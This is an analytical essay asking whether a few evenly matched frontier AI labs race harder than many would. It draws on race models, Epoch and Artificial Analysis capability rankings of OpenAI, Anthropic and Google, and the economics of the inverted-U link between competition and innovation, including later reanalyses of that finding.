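# Close rivalry among a few leading AI labs and the pressure to race

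## What is the argument that fewer AI contenders can mean a fiercer race?

Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For more than a decade, writers on the risks of advanced AI have worried that competition makes such labs hurry. Here, a lab is racing if it develops or releases models faster than it would if no rival could overtake it. A contender is a lab that could plausibly have the most capable model within about a year. The question is whether fewer contenders would mean less racing.

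The common view is that fewer contenders would make the race less fierce, because restraint is easier to arrange among a few. Suppose a pause works only if every lab keeps to it, and each lab thinks any one rival has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. With three labs, each has two rivals, and the chance that both keep to the pause is 81 per cent. With ten labs, each has nine rivals, and the chance that all of them keep to it drops to 39 per cent. Checking is easier too, since an inspector or competitor has fewer sites to watch. And a lab that slows down on its own loses ground to two rivals instead of nine.

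The philosopher Nick Bostrom also argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that, in a large enough pool of developers near the state of the art, one should expect at least one to go ahead with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without adequate safeguards. Using formal models, the economists Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the researcher Wioletta Dziuda suggests policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum thread about an early mathematical model of such a race, one commenter took the model as a reason to want fewer teams and less hostility between them.

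### The counterargument

The opposing claim is that a few evenly matched rivals may race harder than many would. It combines three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others.

Firms gain most from pulling ahead when they are closely matched. A lab whose rivals are a year behind gets little from an extra month of speed, because it will lead anyway. When rivals are neck-and-neck, so close that one advance can change who leads, that month decides the order. Bostrom gives an example of what a lab can lose by delaying. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months of work after the system is otherwise finished. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. Bostrom therefore warns about close competition as well as large pools of competitors in the same paper.

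His earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014), also makes the point about closeness. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a "race dynamic" may arise when several projects are close to developing AI and the first to succeed stands to gain a great deal. All sides then sacrifice safety to improve their odds of winning. These conditions concern closeness and the size of the prize, not the number of projects, except that there must be more than one.

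Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all list OpenAI as their affiliation, reach the same judgement from inside the industry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They write that close frontrunners would probably make it harder for companies to cooperate on safety, because each has more to gain by not cooperating. They suggest that a promise in OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, is the sort of step that might help. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The promise is easiest to apply when one lab is clearly ahead, because when labs are level it is hard to say when OpenAI should start assisting another lab, or which one.

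Each lab also has a better chance of winning when it has fewer rivals. If three labs are equally matched, each has a one in three chance, compared with one in ten in a field of ten. When the prize is nearly the whole market, or something larger than a market, a one in three chance can justify enormous spending, while a lab in a crowded field may settle for a niche. This argument assumes that being first brings a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues caution that it may not. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. AI development may also be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, with no finishing line. Companies would still have a reason to hurry in that case, especially if the gaps between them were small.

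Having fewer contenders can also make the rivalry more personal. In a field of three, the head of a lab knows who might win instead, and may have worked with them or fallen out with them. Askell and colleagues touch on this in a note on "enmity", a term from the earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The more a lab's leaders would hate to see a particular rival win, the more they lose by coming second to it, and the less willing they are to be the first to hold back.

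### Number, closeness, stakes and harshness

People on both sides often use "competition" to mean one of four different things. Two invented industries show how much these can differ.

| | Three level labs | Ten labs, one far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contenders | 3 | 10 |
| Closeness | all within two months of one another | the leader is nine months ahead of the next |
| Stakes | the winner takes 90 per cent of future profits | the winner takes 40 per cent |
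| Harshness of competition for customers | near-identical models, prices close to cost | the leader's model has no substitute, the others serve separate niches, prices hold |

Judged by the number of labs alone, the ten-lab industry should see more racing, but the three-lab industry has more pressure on the other measures, which are the gaps between labs, the stakes, and the harshness of competition. Each measure can also change independently. Adding a fourth lab level with the other three would raise the number but not change the gaps, while a breakthrough at one of the three would open a gap. A law requiring the winner to license its technology would lower the stakes, and long customer contracts would reduce price competition. Economists have studied the harshness of competition separately, and their best-known finding is the "inverted-U", in which innovation first rises and then falls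 as this kind of competition intensifies.

The number of contenders can also fall without any lab closing or merging. If the leader of the ten extended its lead to two years, the other nine would no longer be contenders.

As the table shows, the counterargument depends less on the number of labs than the slogan "fewer means fiercer" suggests. The gain from pulling ahead depends on how close the labs are, and personal rivalry depends on their history. Only the hope of taking everything depends directly on the number of labs, and then only if the stakes are high. The argument therefore also has to assume that labs tend to be more evenly matched when there are fewer of them. This has some plausibility, because if only a few companies can pay for frontier-scale computing, those few may well have similar means. But Bostrom expected the opposite in the case he studied. He argued that when developers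 share their algorithms and code, the field becomes both more crowded and more evenly matched. Whether a smaller field is more evenly matched is an empirical question about the industry.

Arguments about mergers can confuse the number of contenders with the stakes. Forum writers have asked whether human extinction would become less likely if OpenAI took over Anthropic, or if Alphabet, Google's parent company, took over both. One writer answered that the first takeover wouldn't reduce the risk, partly because the remaining players would keep racing, but that the second would, partly because Alphabet has less commercial need for urgent advances in AI. That second reason is about stakes and has little to do with the number of contenders. Another writer replied that going from three contenders to two helps in itself. On this view, each survivor becomes one and a half times as likely to win, so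 it gets more of the benefit from its own spending on safety, and two parties can agree more easily than three.

That reply deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the same arithmetic also supports the other side. A lab with a one-in-two chance of winning has more reason to care whether the prize is worth having, but also more reason to fight for it. Which motive is stronger depends on how much safety work slows a lab down and how much a little extra speed improves its odds. A merger can also widen or narrow the gap between the leading labs. It may put the combined lab far in front, or it may give a lagging lab's chips to a more capable developer, who then catches up with the leader. Formal models disagree even on the direct effect of the number of labs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab races harder as labs are added, while in *Competitive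 development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players behave less recklessly as their number grows.

### Three ways for a race to be fierce

"Fiercer" is also ambiguous, and whether the three level labs or the ten race harder can depend on the measure used. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the three puts 60 units of money, staff and computing into speed and 5 into safety, while each of the ten puts in 20 and 5. Each of the three then puts three times as much into speed as each of the ten, but their total effort on speed is lower, at 180 units against 200. Safety gets 8 per cent of combined spending among the three and 20 per cent among the ten.

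Total effort across the industry is also a poor guide to how fast the best model improves. Ten secretive labs will repeat much of one another's work, and if their budgets are small, none of them may be able to afford a very large training run. For preventing an accident with the most advanced system, the amount of safety work at the lab that builds it first matters more than the industry's total.

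The share that goes to safety matters because safety and speed draw largely on the same resources. In Gan's model, a lab divides all its computing capacity among serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. His illustrative baseline gives 50 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research. Staff time is also limited, so a researcher who spends a month testing a model for dangerous behaviour can't spend that month training the next one.

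Time is the scarcest resource of all, since a lab cannot buy more of it. Some testing takes place after a model exists, and a lab that finds a problem has to spend time fixing it or release the model anyway. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites another line in OpenAI's Charter, in which the company expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

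How much a delay hurts depends on the gaps between labs. In Gan's calibration, a lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 per cent takes about 22 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Gan offers these as scenario numbers, not estimates. A four-month delay of this kind would leave a lab with a nine-month lead still in front, but a lab with a two-month lead would fall behind.

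Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper, had earlier doubted that safety and speed trade off so cleanly. In comments reprinted in *Superintelligence 28*, he suggested that customers may reward careful companies, and that safety and capability may help each other where AI works closely with people. A model that ignores instructions is indeed a bad product as well as a hazard. But the argument from competition still holds when safety and capability overlap a good deal. Askell and colleagues note that safety work can add some speed, as long as the next hour or chip would add more if used elsewhere. The safety work at risk is whatever a lab would not do for commercial reasons alone.

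Hurry alone does not ruin safety, either. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but competition does not make them abandon safety. Askell and colleagues attributed this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which together keep safety above a minimum level, and they judged those incentives to be weaker for AI.

### What closeness does to an agreement

If each lab would prefer a safer industry but gains by cutting corners, the labs have what economists call a collective action problem. In the 2019 paper, cooperating means keeping safety work at an acceptable level, and defecting means letting it drop. Askell and colleagues list five things that help companies cooperate: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain when everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that defects alone, and a large loss when everyone defects.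 The number of companies is not on the list, but it matters because it affects trust, as in the example of the pause.

Their condition for cooperating is short. Let p be the probability that the other side cooperates. Let a be a company's payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect. Then a company should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

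With a = 10, b = 2, c = 8 and d = 4, numbers that are not in the paper, a company should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If the two companies are level, defecting alone is more likely to win the race. If that raises c to 9.5, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Personal bitterness makes it worse to be the one left behind, and if that also lowers b to 1, the threshold rises to 86 per cent. If c rises above 10, no amount of trust is enough.

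Three labs that each trust any one rival at 90 per cent had an 81 per cent chance of a pause holding. If each lab treats its two rivals as a single party that cooperates only if both do, 81 per cent is easily enough when the required chance of cooperation is 50 per cent, barely enough when it is 80 and too low when it is 86. With ten labs the chance falls to 39 per cent, below even the lowest of these thresholds, and this is the best point in favour of the common view. But the leader of the ten may not need an agreement. Askell and colleagues observe that the further a company is ahead of the second-placed one, the less reason it has to sacrifice safety for speed. A lab with a nine-month lead can spend four of those months on safety whatever the others do.

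## How many labs lead, and how close are they?

Whether the counterargument applies to the real industry depends on how far apart the leading labs are. The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research institute Epoch AI calculates this single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of coding, mathematics and other skills.

The index combines more than fifty benchmarks because any single test stops distinguishing between good models once they all score close to 100 per cent. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general capability to its expected score. The curve sits higher on the capability scale for harder tests, and it is steeper for tests where a little extra capability raises the score a lot. Epoch estimates the curves and the models' capabilities together, so it can compare models tested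 on different benchmarks. A model needs results from at least four benchmarks to get an index score.

Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or one point in a little under four weeks. When Epoch launched the index, five points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an independent evaluator. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI agent completes half the time.

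### How often the lead changes hands

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since then has held the top score for 100 days. Epoch AI counted 17 new leaders from February 2024 through June 2026, which stayed in first place for a median of about seven weeks.

But those figures are for models, and OpenAI's models often overtook its own earlier ones. In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, the lead passed from one lab to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, and a lab's median spell in front was about 11 weeks. OpenAI led for 668 of the 831 days between the first and last of these changes, Anthropic for 124 and Google for 39. Google's two spells lasted 16 and 23 days. For most of this period, OpenAI was the usual leader and its rivals kept passing it briefly. The contest was closer than in GPT-4's year, but less even than the seven-week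 figure suggests.

Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. Epoch counts a new leader whenever a model scores higher, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. In the data behind its count of 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.0, just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. By September, this recalculation had put Fable 5 ahead, 162.5 to 161.7, so the two labs are about level.

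The lead continued to pass between labs in the autumn. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counted 12 such changes from GPT-4 to November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174.

### The gap between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, an ECI of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That two-point lead is about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate. Google was about five months behind OpenAI. Its best score at the start of September was 157.1, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August, and OpenAI had passed that level in March.

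A second index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives similar results with different tests. Version 5, published on 27 October 2026, weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. Sixty per cent of the index comes from tests whose questions or answers are private, which makes it harder for a lab to train its models for them. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50.

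Google then closed the gap within weeks. In November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index and took first place from another new Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Google had gone from eight points behind to first place, and lost it again, in about a month. This is the best evidence that these three labs are nearly level. It also shows that a ranking on one day is a poor guide to a lab's prospects, since in October most observers would probably have counted only two leaders.

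The order also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads a coding test with 69.9 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 61.2. On a test of business workflows, Google's model leads with 53.9 per cent, followed by Anthropic's with 51.4 and OpenAI's with 41.4. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on their own set of 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering. Each lab leads at some valuable work, which may reduce the rivalry a little if customers use different models for different jobs.

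### The labs a few months behind

Epoch's September data also cover the labs outside the top three. The last column of the table below shows how much later each listed model was released than the first model from any lab to reach a given score.

| Lab | Best model on 1 September 2026 | ECI | Points behind the leader | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | none |
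| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | none |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |

Six labs, including Google, scored within about two points of one another. These differences are too small to rank the labs with confidence, because Epoch's 90 per cent range for each score is about four or five points wide.

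Different labs lead at different tasks. Of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's models lead on four, OpenAI's on two, and Google's, Meta's and Moonshot's on one each. Moonshot leads on the test of agents that work through a computer's command line.

Chinese labs have usually been further behind than the table shows. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Moonshot's lag in July was about as short as the smallest of those gaps.

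Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, in the months after January 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months, or about 7 points. The true lag may be longer, because Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for benchmarks.

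The Artificial Analysis results support the same conclusion. When the company moved to version 5, which has harder and more private tests, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its weights were not yet available for download. The best models that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. Bostrom expected openness to make the field more crowded and more evenly matched. So far, the field has become crowded a few months behind the leaders, but the leading group is still small.

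### Customers, prices and use

Labs also compete for customers, whose rankings of the labs differ from those based on test scores. Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, ranks the models by those votes. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, Gemini 4 Carbon came first for 9 to 15 November with 1526 points, Meta's Muse Wonder third with 1511 and Claude Opus 5.5 fourth with 1507. OpenAI, which had led the ECI for most of the previous two years, had no model in the top ten.

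These gaps are small too. Arena's points work like chess ratings, so Google's 19-point lead over Anthropic means voters would prefer its model about 53 times in 100. The best Chinese models were about 40 points behind Google's and would still win against it roughly 44 times in 100. In a separate Arena ranking for building web pages, Anthropic held the first three places, with Google fourth and OpenAI fifth. Ordinary users may hardly notice a difference between labs that matters a lot to programmers.

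Customers may not buy the model they prefer, because prices differ widely. Artificial Analysis calculated that a task in its index cost $10.04 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $1.27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored only three points lower. A firm with thousands of routine tasks might well choose the cheaper model.

Because prices vary, a lab's share of revenue can also differ from its share of use, which depends on how much text its models process. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sends to Fable 5.2. Meta charges $0.10 for Muse Ember, a model for repetitive work, as PYMNTS reported. Meta would have to process eighty times as many of these tokens to earn the same amount from them. A lab can therefore have a large share of use and a small share of revenue, or the reverse, and neither share measures how close it is to building the most capable model.

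### What public scores leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but labs also have models that they offer only to selected customers. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations in fields such as cybersecurity. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to vetted security customers. Labs keep other models for internal use and can already use them to help build their successors.

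METR got a rare look at unreleased models between August and October 2026, when it examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR tracked released and unreleased models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 points a year before then. At the faster rate, three months of unreleased progress would be worth about seven points, more than the gap between Anthropic and Google in the September table. A lab that appears level with its rivals in public could be clearly ahead in private, or it could have released everything it has.

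METR's assessment covers only one lab, so it can't show which lab is ahead in unreleased work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Labs therefore have to guess how advanced their rivals are, and a lab that fears a rival's hidden lead has a reason to hurry even when it is ahead.

A small difference in score can also hide a large difference in what a model can do, partly because errors compound over long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, every step must succeed, and errors are independent. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right will finish the task 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets 98 per cent right will finish it only 13 per cent of the time. By the rough equivalence from the ECI's launch, the 8-point lag of open-weight models would mean that closed models could handle tasks about three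 times as long.

Scores on particular skills can jump even more sharply. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 29.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In the Artificial Analysis tests, GPT-6 Astra passed 63 per cent of a set of scientific research tasks, while most of the open-weight models passed fewer than 10 per cent.

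A model's performance also depends on how much computing power it uses when it runs. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. The highest setting costs about ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference in scores is far larger than the gap between the top three labs. A lab with plenty of chips could get better results from the same model than a rival with few.

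For some purposes, though, all the labs still fall equally short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Three contenders or eight

A strict count, limited to labs that held first place on the ECI or the Artificial Analysis index during 2026, gives three: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A loose count would add labs that were no more than about six months behind in September, since they might conceivably take the lead within a year. This adds Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, for a total of eight. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and a seven-month cut-off would also include Z.ai, another Chinese lab.

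The strict count is the better guide to who might win. A lab six points behind would have to gain 20 points in a year to catch up if the frontier gained its usual 14. Google closed a gap of that size in autumn, but it had led before, and none of the other five labs led the ECI between GPT-4's release and September 2026. The premise that a few leaders are level therefore holds for three labs, though there is some doubt about what each has in private.

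The loose count of eight labs matters more for a pause. If the three leaders stopped for six months, the labs behind them could catch up, so the leaders might refuse to stop unless the other five did too. If a lab has 90 per cent trust in each rival, as assumed earlier, the chance that all its rivals keep to a pause is 81 per cent among three labs and 48 per cent among eight.

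## Do firms that are level with each other innovate harder?

The counterargument implies that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are nearly level, each should push harder than it would if it were far ahead or far behind. Economists have a theory about this and some evidence for it. The theory came out of an older dispute over whether competition makes firms innovate more or less.

Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that competition discourages innovation, because rivals soon compete away the profits that would have paid for it. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist also has a weak motive to innovate, since a new product mostly replaces profits it already earns. According to *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021), most formal theories at the turn of the century followed Schumpeter, while newer data on firms showed innovation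 rising with competition. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), which Griffith co-wrote, tried to reconcile the two sides with a model in which competition spurs firms that are level with their rivals and discourages firms that are behind.

### Two firms, at most one step apart

The model has many industries, each with two firms selling identical products. A firm improves its technology one step at a time, and each step lowers its costs. A firm that is one step ahead can set its price at its rival's cost, take the whole market and earn a profit of π₁, while its rival earns nothing. If a step cuts costs by a fifth, for example, π₁ is a fifth of the industry's revenue.

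When the two firms are level, each earns π₀, which depends on how hard they compete on price. The model uses "competition" to mean only this price rivalry between level firms. Firms that collude perfectly split π₁ between them, while firms that undercut each other down to cost earn nothing. The gain from pulling ahead is D = π₁ − π₀, which ranges from half of π₁ under perfect collusion to all of π₁ in an all-out price war.

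Firms choose how much to spend on research. An effort of n produces advances at an average rate of n a year and costs n²/2, so doubling the rate costs four times as much. A laggard can also catch up by copying, which is free and happens at rate h. No firm can get more than one step ahead, because whenever a leader advances again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore gains nothing from research and does none.

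Every firm raises its effort until a little more speed would cost more than it is worth. If firms value future profits almost as much as present ones, each level firm chooses

n₀ = −h + √(h² + 2D)

and a laggard chooses

n₋₁ = −(h + n₀) + √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁).

The formula for level firms can be rearranged as h × n₀ + n₀²/2 = D. If h grows while D stays the same, n₀ must shrink, because a lead that the rival will soon copy is worth less. If D grows, n₀ must grow too, which is the escape-competition effect. Tougher competition makes staying level less profitable but leaves the leader's profit, π₁, unchanged, so level firms do more research to get ahead.

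In the laggard's formula, 2π₁ represents the leader's profit, which the laggard could earn after two advances, one to draw level and one to pull ahead. The h outside the square root lowers the laggard's effort because it may catch up without paying for research. The n₀ outside the root also lowers its effort, because a rival that has lost its lead will try to regain it at that rate. The n₀² inside the root raises its effort, because once level the laggard would have its own chance at the lead. This increase is always smaller than the reduction from the n₀ outside the root, so when competition raises n₀, the laggard's effort falls, which is the Schumpeterian effect. Catching up costs as much as before, but the reward is smaller because the laggard would then be in a price war with its rival.

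### Why the total rises and then falls

Suppose π₁ is 1 and h is 0.5. The table shows what happens as competition goes from perfect collusion to a full price war.

| | D = 0.50 | D = 0.75 | D = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each level firm (π₀) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effort of each level firm (n₀) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Effort of a laggard (n₋₁) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Average spell with the firms level, in years | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
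| Average spell with one firm ahead, in years | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Advances per year in the industry | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

To three decimal places, industry innovation in the last row rises from 1.108 to 1.154, then dips slightly to 1.146. It peaks when D is about 0.81.

The reason is how long an industry spends in each of the two states it alternates between. Two firms stay level until one pulls ahead, and then the leader stays ahead until the laggard catches up. Each cycle contains two advances, so a shorter cycle means more innovation. Raising D from 0.50 to 0.75 shortens the level state by 0.20 years and lengthens the other by only 0.13, so the cycle gets shorter. Raising D from 0.75 to 1.00 shortens the level state by another 0.11 years but lengthens the other by 0.12, so the cycle gets slightly longer.

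The same thing happens across an economy with many such industries. Under perfect collusion, firms are level in 45 per cent of industries, so more competition stimulates innovation in many of them. In a full price war, firms are level in only 29 per cent. In most industries a discouraged laggard has yet to catch up, and further competition mainly delays it. More competition always pushes level firms to innovate more, but its effect on total innovation changes because the share of industries with level firms falls.

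Half of the advances in the last row are laggards catching up, so the best available technology improves at only half the rate shown there. Between the first column and the last, the industry's average spending on research rises by about a third, but its rate of innovation rises by only 3 per cent. The extra spending mostly shortens the time that firms spend level, after which the industry waits longer for the laggard to catch up.

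The shape of the curve also depends on h. With π₁ still at 1, it is an inverted U only when h is between roughly 0.2 and 0.66. If laggards cannot copy at all (h = 0), industry innovation falls steadily as competition increases, from 1.07 to 0.97. If h is 1, it rises steadily from 1.03 to 1.29, because laggards catch up so quickly that the industry is level much of the time. But fast copying also gives each level firm less reason to innovate. In a full price war, n₀ is 1.41 with no copying, 1.00 when h is 0.5 and 0.73 when h is 1.

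### Seventeen British industries

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. The sample includes every firm whose name begins with a letter from A to L and all the large spenders on research, except those with missing data or big mergers. For each industry and year, the researchers averaged the number of American patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. This produced 354 observations.

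They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin, after deducting an estimated cost of capital from profits. A value of 1 means firms sell at cost. The values ranged from 0.87, for makers of office and computing machinery in 1973, to 0.99, for car makers in 1982. They preferred margins to a count of firms or market share because many British firms sold abroad, so their share of the British market could be very misleading.

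As competition increased, patents first rose and then fell. The fitted curve that adjusts for lasting differences between industries peaks at a margin of just over 5 per cent, close to the sample median. It implies about 36 per cent fewer patents at a margin of 10 per cent than at the peak, and about 31 per cent fewer at a margin of 1 per cent. The shape was the same with research spending in place of patents, but so few firms reported their spending that the result was not statistically significant.

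The causation behind this correlation could run the other way, since a firm with a successful invention can charge more. The researchers therefore also used changes in competition that came from policy, namely the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market and interventions by the British competition authority. These reached different industries in different years. There was an intervention in brewing in 1986, for example, and a privatisation in steel in 1987. Using these policy changes barely altered the estimates.

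Closeness between firms matters most for the AI question, and the paper tests its effect directly. The researchers measured how far each firm's productivity lagged behind that of the most productive firm in its industry. Industries with smaller gaps had more patents at every level of competition and a steeper inverted-U, as one would expect if level firms react most strongly to competition. But the statistical support is weaker than the paper's graph suggests, because the two terms that let the curve vary with the gap are significant together but not separately.

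The gaps between firms were also wider in more competitive industries, which is a little surprising because tough competition should drive out the weakest firms and leave the survivors closer together. In the model, however, competition pushes level firms to work harder to get ahead, and one of them eventually succeeds. Firms therefore tend not to stay level unless copying lets the others catch up.

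### Does the curve survive other data?

In *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners*, written after the prize drew attention to the 2005 paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) suspected that the paper's method had produced the inverted-U. The paper's main estimates come from a quadratic curve, and a quadratic that flattens out must eventually turn down, whether or not the data do. A reader of his blog demonstrated this with the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 100, which keep rising even though the best-fitting quadratic peaks at about 82 and then falls.

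Gelman then found the original data on the website of Nick Bloom, one of the paper's authors, and tried again with a more flexible curve. It joins two straight lines with a smooth bend and lets each line slope up or down. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), he reports that the second line sloped downwards in all 4,000 of his simulated fits. The data did show an inverted-U, although he thought the authors had been somewhat lucky to find it with quadratics.

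He still had doubts about patents as a measure of innovation, and some of the numbers baffled him, such as the large count for furniture. His later preprint, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), adds the more serious reservation that the result depends on assuming the curve has the same shape in every industry. If furniture, cars and computers respond differently to competition, 354 observations are too few to show how.

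Japanese data have the same weakness. *Competition and Innovation: An inverted-U relationship using Japanese industry data* covers 1964 to 2006 and finds the inverted-U when all industries and decades share one slope. The pattern becomes fragile when the slopes can differ, which is a reason for caution in applying the curve to a single new industry such as AI.

Hashmi (2013), in another paper called *Competition and Innovation*, did not find the inverted-U among listed American manufacturers. He used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition that firms had not caused themselves, and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. To explain the difference from Britain, he changed the model to assume that British industries were more level than American ones, and his data supported this assumption. More competition would then have discouraged many American laggards and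 stimulated few level firms. Hashmi's result counts against a universal inverted-U but fits the claim that closeness matters. It is weaker support than a successful prediction, because he changed the model after seeing the American results. He also accepts that differences between the two samples could be responsible.

Griffith and Van Reenen list further studies on both sides. Swiss, Dutch, French and South African data support the inverted-U, and Swedish data cast doubt on it. In Spain, innovation simply rose with competition, perhaps because laggards facing bankruptcy innovated to survive. Correa reanalysed the 2005 data and found a break in 1982, when the United States set up a new appeals court for patent cases. Competition and innovation rose together before that year and had no clear relationship after it. Since the 2005 paper uses counts of American patents, a change in American patent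 law might well have altered what those counts measured.

Evidence from breaking up monopolies and cartels is mixed too. According to the same review, innovation increased after the American government split up the telephone company AT&T. But a study of prosecuted American cartels found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after prosecutors ended them. Its author's explanation was that colluding firms had more money to spend on research. This result fits poorly with the escape-competition effect, because firms in a cartel have less competition to escape.

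Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted-U has "held up reasonably well" and that innovation rises with competition more often than it falls. Griffith was judging her own work, but the second conclusion seems fair. The downward half of the curve is less secure. It also matters less here, because the claim about AI labs concerns level firms, and more competition should always make those firms innovate more.

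### An experiment with level players and laggards

Field data cannot cleanly compare level firms with laggards, because firms don't end up in those positions at random. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) turned the model into a computer game for students in Zurich, so that the positions could be assigned at random.

Each industry had two players. In each round, one of them could buy up to an 80 per cent chance of advancing one step. The cost rose steeply, from 54 points for a 30 per cent chance to 216 for a 60 per cent chance. The leader earned 200 points a round, while the laggard earned nothing but got 30 percentage points added to its chance for free. Level players each earned 100 points a round in the version without competition and nothing in the version with full competition.

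In the first experiment, 86 people played games of uncertain length. In some sessions the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, and in others it had an 80 per cent chance. The researchers compared only players' first-round choices, since chance alone decided who was level or behind at that point.

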